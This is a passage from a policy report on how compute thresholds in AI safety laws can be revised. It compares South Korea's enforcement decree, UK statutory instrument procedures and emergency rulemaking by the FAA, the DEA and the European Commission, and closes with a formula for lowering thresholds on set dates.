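The need for regular attention is a better argument for delegation than the need for speed. Legislators can act quickly when they have decided a subject is important, and Illinois passed a whole law in 56 days, but an outdated threshold attracts little notice until something goes wrong. An agency with a duty to review the threshold and the power to change it would have to make a decision every year. California's department must review the threshold but cannot change it, so the number could stay at 10^26 even if the department gave the right advice every January.

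## South Korea and the United Kingdom: thresholds in secondary legislation

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts safety duties on the developers of very large models, but the National Assembly left the government to set the compute threshold. The government chose 10^26 FLOP and put the number in a presidential decree, a form of secondary legislation that the cabinet approves and the president signs. It can change the number the same way, without a vote in the Assembly. The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law, but its ministers make many other rules by statutory instrument. During the coronavirus pandemic, some of those rules took effect within hours.

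### The Korean threshold

South Korea largely borrowed its 10^26 threshold from the United States. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, explained the choice in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It cited advances in technology and the US threshold, and noted that the EU's was 10^25. Asia Business Daily had reported in September 2025 that the number came from an American national security memorandum. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order that introduced 10^26, although California adopted the same number later that month.

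The Korean decree sets its threshold by the cumulative number of operations used in training. English-language summaries often misstate it in operations per second, which would measure speed, as the old limit on supercomputer exports did.

According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the duties apply to a model that reaches 10^26 FLOP only if it is also state of the art and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree also referred to criteria that the ministry sets by public notice. A ministry can issue such a notice without cabinet approval, so it can adjust these criteria faster than the compute threshold.

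But the extra conditions can only take models out of the law's scope. A developer has no safety duties in Korea for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable the model is, and the ministry can't designate it by name as the European Commission could. The state-of-the-art condition also narrows the scope over time, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP stops qualifying once the leading models are much more advanced.

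In January 2026 the government said no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions (The Korea Herald, *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Outside estimates had put xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the government must have doubted those estimates or relied on the other conditions. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that officials would consider compute, technical level and other conditions together. He described the duties as a precaution against much more powerful future systems (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*).

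Developers of qualifying models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The ministry's non-binding guidelines call for them to update their risk assessments every quarter and assign the work to a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Developers also need a system for responding to safety incidents. They must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, describe their initial response within seven days and, within 15 days, report how they resolved it. They have three months from determining that a model meets the conditions to submit their safety documents.

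The ministry can fine a company at most 30 million won, about $20,300, and only if the company ignores an order to correct a problem. That is about 0.03% of the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate it costs to rent the chips for 10^26 operations. The ministry has also suspended most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Even an up-to-date threshold would therefore have had little force in 2026.

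### A year to write and two months to amend

The ministry took a little over a year to produce the decree. It announced on 15 January 2025 that it had started drafting (Digital Policy Alert, *Enforcement Decree of Framework Act on Development of Artificial Intelligence*). It aimed to publish a draft by the end of June but released one on 8 September (Lee 2026, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). The president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, 371 days after the announcement and one day before the Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*).

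Most of that year was spent on other subjects, such as labels for AI-generated images and the definition of "high-impact" AI in fields like health care. A decree that changed only the compute threshold would be a few lines long.

Korean law requires several steps even for a short amendment. The ministry consults other ministries and then publishes the draft for comment. The Administrative Procedures Act requires at least 40 days' notice unless there are special circumstances. The ministry can skip notice if events that were hard to foresee make the rule urgent, or if notice would seriously harm public safety or welfare. After the comment period, the draft goes through regulatory review, legal review by the Ministry of Government Legislation, a meeting of vice-ministers and the cabinet. The president then signs the decree, and the government promulgates it in the official gazette.

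A decree that imposes duties should normally take effect at least 30 days after promulgation, but the government can shorten this wait for urgent reasons. The National Assembly doesn't vote at any stage. It can tell the government that a decree conflicts with the Act, but it can't annul the decree.

South Korea has already amended its AI decree once, so the original and the amendment can be compared. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* gives the notice period for the original decree. The law firm Shin & Kim's bulletin *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) gives the timetable for the amendment, and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) gives the date of its approval.

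| Step | Original decree | First amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice begins | 12 November 2025 | 21 May 2026 |
| Comments close | 22 December 2025 | 19 June 2026 |
| Final approval | Signed 21 January 2026 | Approved 14 July 2026 |
| In force | 22 January 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Days from notice to force | 71 | 61 |

The notice period for the amendment was only 29 days, although there was no apparent emergency. The ministry had a deadline because the changes to the Act that required the new decree were due to take effect on 21 July. The amendment dealt with public procurement, support for start-ups and AI research institutes, but did not change the compute threshold. Since it mostly offered benefits, few people had reason to complain about the short notice, whereas a company about to come under new safety duties would be more likely to object.

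Korea can therefore change a threshold about two months after publishing a draft, compared with five for an ordinary EU delegated act. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold would drift by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. In an emergency, the government could skip the notice period and the wait after promulgation. The reviews and the cabinet meeting might then take two or three weeks, but this is a rough estimate because the ministry has never used the emergency procedure for the AI decree. The exception for events that were hard to foresee would cover a sudden algorithmic advance but not steady progress.

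This speed leaves officials less time to consider public comments. On 24 December 2025, two days after comments on the original decree closed, the ministry said it would finalise the text largely as drafted (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Officials can't have weighed many new arguments in that time, but they had been collecting opinions since September, so the public also had a chance to influence the decree before the formal notice.

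### Proposals to drop compute

The decree can change the compute threshold, but the Act makes cumulative compute the test for the safety duties. In March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a study group to consider improvements. The group's opening papers listed five changes that would require amending the Act, including basing the safety duties on a system's actual risk instead of its training compute, according to ZDNet Korea (2026), in *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법*. The five were examples drawn from earlier comments, and the ministry had not committed to any of them.

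The proposal arose partly because the threshold covered no Korean company. The ministry had said that reaching 10^26 FLOP would take tens of thousands of chips running for months. The lack of covered companies is a weak objection to a precaution against future systems, because such a rule should cover few or no models at first. Distillation and reasoning training are better reasons to reconsider the metric.

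With a test of actual risk, as with other capability tests, a developer could not know before training whether the law would cover its model. Korea could avoid this problem by keeping the compute threshold and adding risk as an alternative ground for coverage.

One bill, proposed on 3 August 2026 by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other members, comes close to doing that. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts it among nine bills to amend the Act introduced in about six weeks. Like the European Commission's designation power, the proposed power could cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

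The ministry planned to finish first drafts of its own reforms by June and submit them in the last quarter of the year to the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That decision makes an amendment to the Act more likely, but it doesn't settle whether the Act will keep using compute. The Assembly would have to pass any change of metric, so Korea couldn't use the faster decree process to update the part of the threshold that is hardest to keep current.

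### Britain's missing AI law

The United Kingdom's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most advanced AI models, but in December 2026 the country still had no statute placing safety duties on them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024) argued that the law should leave its thresholds to secondary legislation or to expert bodies.

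The paper says that compute and training cost are both limited as ways to identify risky models. It predicts that Britain will need "dynamic composite thresholds", which combine several imperfect measures and change over time. It concludes that writing thresholds into an Act would be premature because nobody had worked out how to define or update composite ones.

The contributors included academics, policy researchers and staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though not all of them endorsed every point. Companies may prefer a threshold that officials can change, because one department is easier to persuade than a whole parliament. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since Parliament routinely delegates technical tasks such as keeping a number current.

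An Act that sets a composite threshold needs to let ministers change every part of it. Otherwise, a British minister could be as constrained as the California agency would have been under SB 1047, which had a fixed cost threshold.

### Three kinds of statutory instrument

A UK AI Act could apply its duties to models trained with more compute than "the amount specified in regulations". The technology secretary would set the amount in a statutory instrument. The Act would also have to say which parliamentary procedure applies, and that choice largely determines how fast the amount can change.

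Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and formally presents it to Parliament, a step called laying. By convention, the instrument takes effect at least 21 days later, although ministers can shorten this period if they explain why. Either House can annul the instrument, normally within 40 days. But the government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so opponents may never get a debate. The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979.

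Under the draft affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft before Parliament and signs it only after both the Commons and the House of Lords have approved it. A committee of MPs usually debates the draft for up to 90 minutes before the full Commons votes. The procedure tends to take two or three months, mostly because the draft has to wait in a queue.

Under the made affirmative procedure, the minister signs the instrument first and it can take effect immediately. Both Houses must then approve it within a period set by the parent Act, usually 28 or 40 days, or it lapses.

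| Procedure | Usual time from laying to effect | Vote by Parliament | If Parliament doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 21 days | Only if opponents secure one | The new threshold stays |
| Draft affirmative | Two to three months | Both Houses, beforehand | The new threshold never takes effect |
| Made affirmative | None | Both Houses, afterwards | The new threshold lapses |

Parliament can normally only accept or reject an instrument, whichever procedure applies. If a minister proposed 10^25 FLOP and most MPs preferred 3 × 10^25, they would have to reject the proposal and hope the minister made a new one. The 28-day and 40-day periods exclude long recesses, so a made affirmative instrument signed at the start of the summer can stay in force for months before Parliament votes on it.

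The draft affirmative procedure is too slow for an emergency but would work for regular updates. At the same sixfold rate, the threshold would drift by about 30% to 60% while Parliament considered the draft. The negative procedure would limit the drift to about 11%, but it gives Parliament much less control over which companies have legal duties.

Britain recently set a technical threshold through secondary legislation. The Online Safety Act 2023 places extra duties on large internet platforms and leaves the government to define which platforms qualify, based on their number of users and their features. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its advice on the thresholds in March 2024. The government laid draft regulations before Parliament on 16 December, and they took effect 73 days later, on 27 February 2025. The parliamentary stage took less than a quarter of the time between Ofcom's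 advice and the regulations taking effect. Several peers objected that the regulations left out small but dangerous websites. They could record their regret but could not change the regulations to include those sites, and the thresholds took effect as the government had written them.

### Henry VIII powers

Parliament could instead write 10^26 FLOP into the Act and let ministers replace the figure by statutory instrument. Lawyers call a power that lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament a Henry VIII power, after a 1539 statute that gave the king's proclamations the force of law. The European Commission has much the same power over the AI Act's threshold.

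Henry VIII powers have a bad reputation because some are extremely wide. A clause that lets ministers amend any Act as they consider appropriate would let them rewrite laws on subjects Parliament had not considered. A clause that only lets them change a compute threshold is much narrower, although the threshold still determines which companies must comply. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers in each government bill, and it expects ministers to justify a Henry VIII power and usually to use an affirmative procedure for it.

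It makes no practical difference to a developer whether the number is in the Act or in regulations made under it, but if the Act leaves the number blank, the threshold can't take effect until the first regulations are ready. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and had no thresholds for its largest platforms until 16 months later. Putting the first number in the Act, with a narrow Henry VIII power to change it by regulations, would avoid that delay and let MPs debate and amend the original number.

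As in the United States, a power to change the threshold amount would not let officials change the metric. Letting ministers change the metric too would make the law more adaptable, but would also bring it closer to the wide powers that worry the Lords.

### Law within hours

During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers used the made affirmative procedure on a far larger scale than an AI law would require. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 normally requires both Houses to approve important health regulations in draft. A minister can skip that step by declaring the matter urgent, but the regulations then lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them.

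Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced England's first lockdown on 23 March 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made the regulations at 1 p.m. on 26 March, with immediate effect, making it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse. He laid them before Parliament an hour and a half later, but Parliament had begun its Easter break the previous day. Ministers had already amended the regulations once by the time the Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect. The Lords approved them on 12 May. The regulations would have lapsed without Parliament's approval within 28 days, but the break did not count towards that limit.

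Few people would argue that Hancock should have waited for a vote in March 2020, but critics have a stronger case against ministers for continuing to use the urgent procedure once they had time to plan. Ministers sometimes published regulations only hours before they took effect, and Parliament debated some after ministers had already amended them. In June 2021 the House of Lords Constitution Committee reported that most of the pandemic's new laws, including the most far-reaching, had come in as secondary legislation, often without Parliament's prior approval.

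In November 2021 two other Lords committees argued that the problem went beyond the pandemic. *Government by Diktat*, from the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, and *Democracy Denied?*, from the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, both criticised skeleton bills, which set up a power and leave most of the policy to ministers. Parliament can amend a bill but not the later instrument, so a skeleton bill moves the important decisions to the stage where MPs and peers have the least influence.

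The government made one useful concession during the pandemic. On 30 September 2020, under pressure from its own MPs, Hancock promised that "wherever possible" Parliament would vote on significant national measures before they took effect. The government kept that promise for England's second national lockdown. Johnson announced the lockdown on 31 October, the government laid the regulations on 3 November, the Commons approved them by 516 votes to 38 on 4 November, and they took effect on 5 November.

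That is the more relevant precedent for a compute threshold. When Parliament is sitting and the government wants a vote, requiring the vote first need not add more than a day or two. The 39-day gap in the spring came from a parliamentary break and the government's choice of dates. An AI Act could prevent another such gap by counting calendar days or requiring a recall of Parliament.

### Would Parliament have enough control?

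Critics of skeleton bills have a good case against leaving a compute threshold entirely blank, because MPs voting on the bill wouldn't know whether it covered five companies or five hundred and couldn't judge whether its duties were proportionate. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the first law to cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems. Parliament could write that aim into the Act and let ministers set a threshold that achieves it.

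Ministers usually defend delegation by saying that Parliament has too little time to keep technical details up to date. They are right about a number that may need to change every six months, because an ordinary bill goes through several stages in each House and competes for time with the rest of the government's programme. But the argument justifies delegating only technical details, and ministers have often used it for plainly political choices. The present government has accepted some of this criticism. In October 2024 its attorney general, Lord Hermer, warned in a lecture that relying too heavily on delegated powers, Henry VIII clauses and skeleton legislation upsets the balance between Parliament and government.

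Setting a compute threshold is partly a technical decision and partly a political one. Experts can estimate how much less compute a capability needs this year than last, but they can't decide how many companies should have to do extra safety work. An Act could separate the two decisions by letting ministers freely adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress and requiring a vote before any larger change.

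The Act could also reserve the made affirmative procedure for lowering the threshold. Urgency is a weak justification for raising it, because companies waiting for relief can keep complying for another two months.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) to become an independent technical body without regulatory powers. AISI could then advise on the threshold while a minister answered to Parliament for the decision. If the law also required AISI to publish its advice, MPs would know when a minister had ignored it. They still could not amend the minister's number, only accept or reject it, but they would have an independent figure to compare it with.

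## Emergency rules that take effect within days in other fields

Britain's pandemic regulations could take effect within hours because ministers were allowed to seek Parliament's approval afterwards. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and trade have similar powers, which they also use outside national emergencies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue emergency directives to airlines, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily ban a drug, and the European Commission can use urgency procedures for some secondary legislation.

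### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct a safety defect in a type of aircraft. To issue one, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally takes public comments first, but can skip this step for good cause. In an emergency, it sends the directive directly to known owners and operators, who are bound by it immediately.

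On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found that a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had given false readings. Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018).

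The FAA relied on Boeing's own analysis, which showed that one faulty sensor could make the flight control system push the nose down repeatedly. It gave airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The published version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), estimated that this would take an hour per aircraft and cost a total of $3,825 for the 45 aircraft on the US register. It came out on 6 December and invited comments until 22 January 2019. The FAA called the directive "interim action" but set no expiry date and no deadline for a permanent solution.

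On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended 737 MAX flights two days later, while investigators were still working on the exact causes of an earlier 737 MAX crash (EASA, *Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). The FAA at first said it had no data showing the aircraft was unsafe, but grounded it on 13 March, hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring it (Miller and Gillies, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*, 2019). The FAA had last grounded a new type of aircraft in 2013, after battery fires on the Boeing 787 (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019).

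Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with an emergency order rather than an airworthiness directive. The head of the FAA can issue such orders, with immediate effect, on finding an emergency in air safety. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) explains that new information from the wreckage, together with better satellite tracking of the flight path, indicated "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again with passengers. The order had no expiry date, and anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to ask a court to review it.

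The grounding lasted 20 months. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a permanent directive and took comments before deciding. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) proposed requiring new flight control and cockpit display software, rerouted wiring and revised pilot instructions. The final version replaced the 2018 directive, and FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) ended the grounding that November. Each airline still had to make the changes and train its pilots before its aircraft could fly.

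### What inquiries found about the first directive

The FAA had good evidence of the fault in November 2018, but its remedy was too weak. The directive told pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, so it depended on them responding well. It did not mention the software responsible, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which Boeing had left out of pilots' manuals. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's safety assessments had also assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly to such a fault. Boeing had not tested how they would cope with the many alarms that a bad sensor sets off at once.

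The FAA soon had reason to doubt that the directive was enough. In December 2018, less than a month after issuing it, the agency estimated that without a software change there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing was still working on a fix when the second crash happened, 123 days after the directive. In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee criticised the FAA for letting the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

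Investigators disagree about how much the directive's instructions were to blame for that crash. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the electric motor that was pushing the nose down, as the instructions required, but they could not move the tail surface by hand and turned the power back on. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's mistakes, such as flying too fast. Even if the instructions were enough for a crew that followed them perfectly, the FAA needed a remedy that allowed for mistakes.

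The FAA could have learned this without acting more slowly in November. It produced the directive in nine days, and its mistake was to leave it in place after its own estimate had shown the danger of relying on it for long. A fixed date for reconsidering the directive would have forced officials to decide publicly whether the aircraft should still be flying.

### Temporary bans on drugs

The DEA places the most tightly controlled drugs in Schedule I, the category for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To place a drug there permanently, it has to request a scientific evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services, consider eight factors and offer a hearing. If the department recommends against controlling the drug, the DEA can't control it.

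The emergency procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, removes that veto. The DEA must find that a temporary ban is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and considers only three factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. It must notify the health department, consider any comments and publish a notice at least 30 days before the ban. The ban lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by up to a year if it has begun the procedure for a permanent ban. The temporary ban ends when that procedure does.

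The law says that courts can't review a temporary order, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant could still challenge one in a criminal trial. The Court also rejected a nondelegation challenge, finding that Congress had given officials enough guidance on when to use the power. The ruling is a useful precedent for a law that lets an agency change an AI compute threshold in an emergency.

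For several years the DEA used the procedure against individual chemicals. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter its molecule in many ways and keep its effects. Between 2015 and early 2018 the agency issued eight temporary orders against 17 such variants. DEA (2018) explains that manufacturers abroad responded to each ban by making a slightly different molecule, which traffickers then sold as uncontrolled.

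On 6 February 2018 the agency instead banned a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances". The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms, and covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of them, including drugs that nobody had made at the time. The DEA names individual members of the class as it finds them. Its *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019) named five, which were already illegal under the 2018 order.

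The process took 92 days. The DEA wrote to the health department on 6 November 2017, and the department replied 23 days later that it had no objection. The DEA's notice of intent appeared on 29 December, and the order took effect 39 days after that. This is slow compared with the FAA, but much faster than ordinary rulemaking.

The DEA had strong evidence of harm, since deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone had doubled in a year, to 20,145 in the twelve months to January 2017. It had weaker evidence about the class as a whole, reasoning that because known variants with these changes acted like fentanyl, the rest probably would too. But the class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows the effects of many, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

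The class ban seems to have reduced the spread of new fentanyl variants. GAO reported in 2021 that law enforcement had encountered far fewer since the order. But deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, to more than 70,000 in 2021, mostly because traffickers were selling fentanyl itself, which was already controlled.

### A two-year order that lasted seven

The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. The DEA could extend it by a year only if it had started the permanent procedure, and it apparently hadn't done so because it lacked the evidence it needed on thousands of untested chemicals. On the day of the deadline, Congress extended the order to 6 May 2021, and it later passed several more extensions. Congress made the ban permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), dated 16 July 2025, almost seven and a half years after the temporary order began.

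At each deadline, Congress had to either extend the ban or let controls on dangerous drugs weaken overnight. Few legislators would let them weaken, whatever they thought of the evidence. The deadlines kept Congress responsible for the policy, since the DEA could not continue it alone, but they did not lead to the scientific findings that a permanent rule would normally need.

The final law has much the same weaknesses as the order. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service argue that the definition covers harmless substances and misses dangerous opioids with other structures. Some bills would have created a quick way to release a substance from control if it turned out to pose little risk, but Congress left this out, so the DEA can release one only through its usual, slower procedure.

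### The EU's urgency procedures

The Commission can use an urgency procedure only if allowed by the law it is applying, called the basic act. One such procedure is for implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission normally has to submit a draft to a committee of member states first, usually at least 14 days before the committee meets.

Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) lets the Commission adopt an act before submitting it to the committee when there are "duly justified imperative grounds of urgency". The act applies immediately, and the Commission must submit it to the committee within 14 days. It lasts at most six months unless the underlying law provides otherwise. Under the stricter of the two committee procedures, the Commission must repeal the act at once if the committee rejects it. Rejection takes a qualified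 majority, so the act stays in force until it expires if the member states are too divided to reach one. The part of the EU's animal health law on *Emergency Measures*, for example, allows such acts against serious risks.

On 29 January 2021, a week after AstraZeneca warned that it would deliver far fewer Covid-19 vaccine doses than planned, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), which required companies to obtain permission to export vaccines. The regulation, published the next day, let national authorities refuse permission if exports threatened deliveries the EU had ordered. Global Compliance News describes the regulation as adopted under the urgency procedure, which for an implementing act normally means Article 8.

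The haste caused a diplomatic row. The Commission's first text would also have triggered an emergency clause in the Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland, to stop vaccines from reaching Britain through the region. The Commission had not consulted the Irish government, and it dropped that part of the text within hours. A committee of member states would almost certainly have caught the mistake if it had seen the draft.

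The export rule could last only six weeks. On 11 March the European Commission adopted a successor, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), under a different article of the same export law, and the controls continued, with changes, until the end of the year. As with fentanyl, officials treated the expiry date as a deadline for renewal, although here they replaced the emergency act rather than extending it.

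Some laws contain a separate urgency procedure for delegated acts, which Article 97 of the AI Act lacks. Under a typical clause, from the *Miscellaneous Provisions* of one EU directive, the act enters into force without delay and the Commission explains the urgency to Parliament and the Council. If either objects, the Commission must repeal the act immediately.

The European Commission used such a clause after Russia invaded Ukraine. General permits still let companies send Russia some goods with both civilian and military uses, including telecommunications equipment and items returning after repair. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/699* (2022) removed Russia from three of these permits. The Commission adopted it on 3 May 2022, 68 days after the invasion began, and published it on 4 May. It took effect on 5 May. The EU had introduced its main export restrictions within days of the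 invasion, so the regulation closed a smaller gap late, and the urgency procedure saved time only after adoption.

### What makes speed acceptable

The table compares the legal rules behind these decisions.

| Measure | Who decides | Required finding | Time to effect | Expiry | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive | Senior FAA official | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | On receipt | None | Public comments |
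| FAA emergency order | Head of the FAA | Emergency in air safety | Immediate | None | Court, if asked within 60 days |
| Temporary drug order | Head of the DEA | Imminent hazard to public safety | At least 30 days after notice | 2 years, plus up to 1 | Rulemaking with a hearing, if the DEA wants a permanent ban |
| Article 8 implementing act | Commission | Imperative grounds of urgency | Immediate | Usually 6 months | Committee, within 14 days |
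| Urgent delegated act | Commission | Imperative grounds of urgency | Without delay | None | Parliament or Council can object |

Most of the fast decisions were narrow. In November 2018 the FAA had to decide whether a false sensor reading could push down the nose of one type of aircraft. The 2022 delegated act removed one country from three lists. The fentanyl order was much broader, and the DEA never gathered enough evidence to make it permanent through its own procedure.

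These regulators also already had experts. The FAA's engineers knew the 737 MAX, and the health department could check for approved medicines in the fentanyl class within weeks. The EU took almost a year to appoint its scientific panel on AI, so an emergency procedure would have been little use before then. But existing experts can be too close to the industry. Boeing supplied the analysis behind the first directive and had a strong interest in a remedy that kept the aircraft flying.

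Three of the five measures have no expiry date. A short time limit is a useful safeguard when officials can collect better evidence before it runs out. Otherwise, they have to renew the measure on the same weak evidence or drop it without knowing whether it is still needed.

The duty to justify a measure afterwards varies just as much. Article 8 is the strictest, because the Commission must go before a committee that can force a repeal. The FAA only had to invite and consider comments on its 2018 directive. When the second crash happened, 47 days after the comment period closed, the aircraft was still flying under the same instructions. A later review should therefore include a deadline for a new decision.

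The less a temporary measure costs to obey and reverse, the less evidence officials should need for it. The 2018 directive cost American airlines almost nothing, while the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Lowering a compute threshold for a few months would fall between the two, because developers would have to test their models and write reports but could generally keep selling the models.

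### Where the comparison with AI fails

Emergency rules in aviation and drug control can rest on physical evidence, such as the wreckage from a crash or a laboratory's identification of a seized drug. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and are far less certain. If an agency lowered its compute threshold based on those estimates, its rule would be much easier to challenge than one from the FAA.

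Regulators in other fields don't always wait for proof of cause. Elwell grounded the 737 MAX because of similarities between two crashes, and the DEA's ban included chemicals that did not yet exist. But both had proof of harm, since the two crashes had killed 346 people and opioids were killing thousands every year. A compute threshold is meant to cover a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, so if the law required similar proof of harm, officials could lower the threshold only after it had failed.

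It is also harder to tell who a compute threshold covers. The FAA could send its directive to every American operator because aircraft are registered, but a regulator that lowered a threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP might not know which developers had models between the two. The DEA could not identify every trafficker in advance either, but it could test a sample to establish whether the substance belonged to the banned class. No such test exists for training compute, so the regulator would need the developer's records.

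The fentanyl order is the closest parallel to a compute threshold because it also relied on a proxy. The DEA used chemical structure to predict a drug's effects, much as legislators use compute to predict what a model can do. By defining a class, it stopped manufacturers from evading bans by slightly changing the molecule, but it also banned substances that may be harmless. A lower compute threshold would likewise make evasion harder and cover models that may be harmless. But a compute threshold goes out of date as the capability of models trained with 10^25 FLOP changes, whereas a molecule has the same effects even when chemists find cheaper ways to make it.

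The FAA lifted the grounding after Boeing changed the aircraft, but a more efficient training method remains available once developers know it. If officials introduced an emergency threshold because of such a method, they could not let it lapse until they had replaced it with a permanent one or shown that the models it covered were not dangerous.

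## How a threshold could be revised within days and stay accountable

Many proposals for AI regulation state only that compute thresholds should change, and fewer specify what would trigger a change and who could block it. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), described two "competing truths": the law needs some threshold, and any threshold will become obsolete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that legislators make any threshold they write into law changeable.

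Suppose the law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a company releases a model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its new training method needs only a tenth of the usual compute, so the model is as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP using older methods. The threshold does not cover this model and will not cover the models of competitors who copy the method.

### A formula with fixed dates

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold that regulators update from a dynamic one that moves by a rule. The simplest rule lowers the threshold on set dates at an assumed yearly rate:

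T = T₀ / g^t,

where T₀ is the starting threshold, g is the assumed yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years since the start. With a start at 10^25 FLOP in January 2027, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Date | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| January 2028 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
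| January 2029 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |

A formula updates the threshold without procedural delay, and developers planning a training run know what the threshold will be on any future date. Legislators also control it fully, because they vote on the rate. But they must choose that rate from estimates that disagree widely, and the error compounds. If they assume a sixfold annual gain and the true gain is threefold, the threshold will be half as high as it should be after one year and a quarter as high after two.

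The threshold would also soon cover models that nobody meant to regulate so heavily. If it fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in about two years and seven months. In the EU, the basic duties for general-purpose models begin at roughly 10^23 FLOP, so nearly every such model would then have the duties meant for the most powerful ones. At Heim and Koessler's price, renting the chips for 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000.

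A formula therefore needs a lower limit and a set date for re-estimating the rate. Fixed dates seem to help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. But no schedule would help much in the test case, because a formula that lowers the threshold sixfold each year would take almost 13 months to go from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^24.

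Some researchers would instead keep the threshold fixed and change how the law counts operations, an approach called effective compute. A statute might set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level", much as a law can fix a sum of money in 2023 prices. Officials would publish a conversion rate each year, and a model trained with better methods would be counted as using more operations than it actually did.

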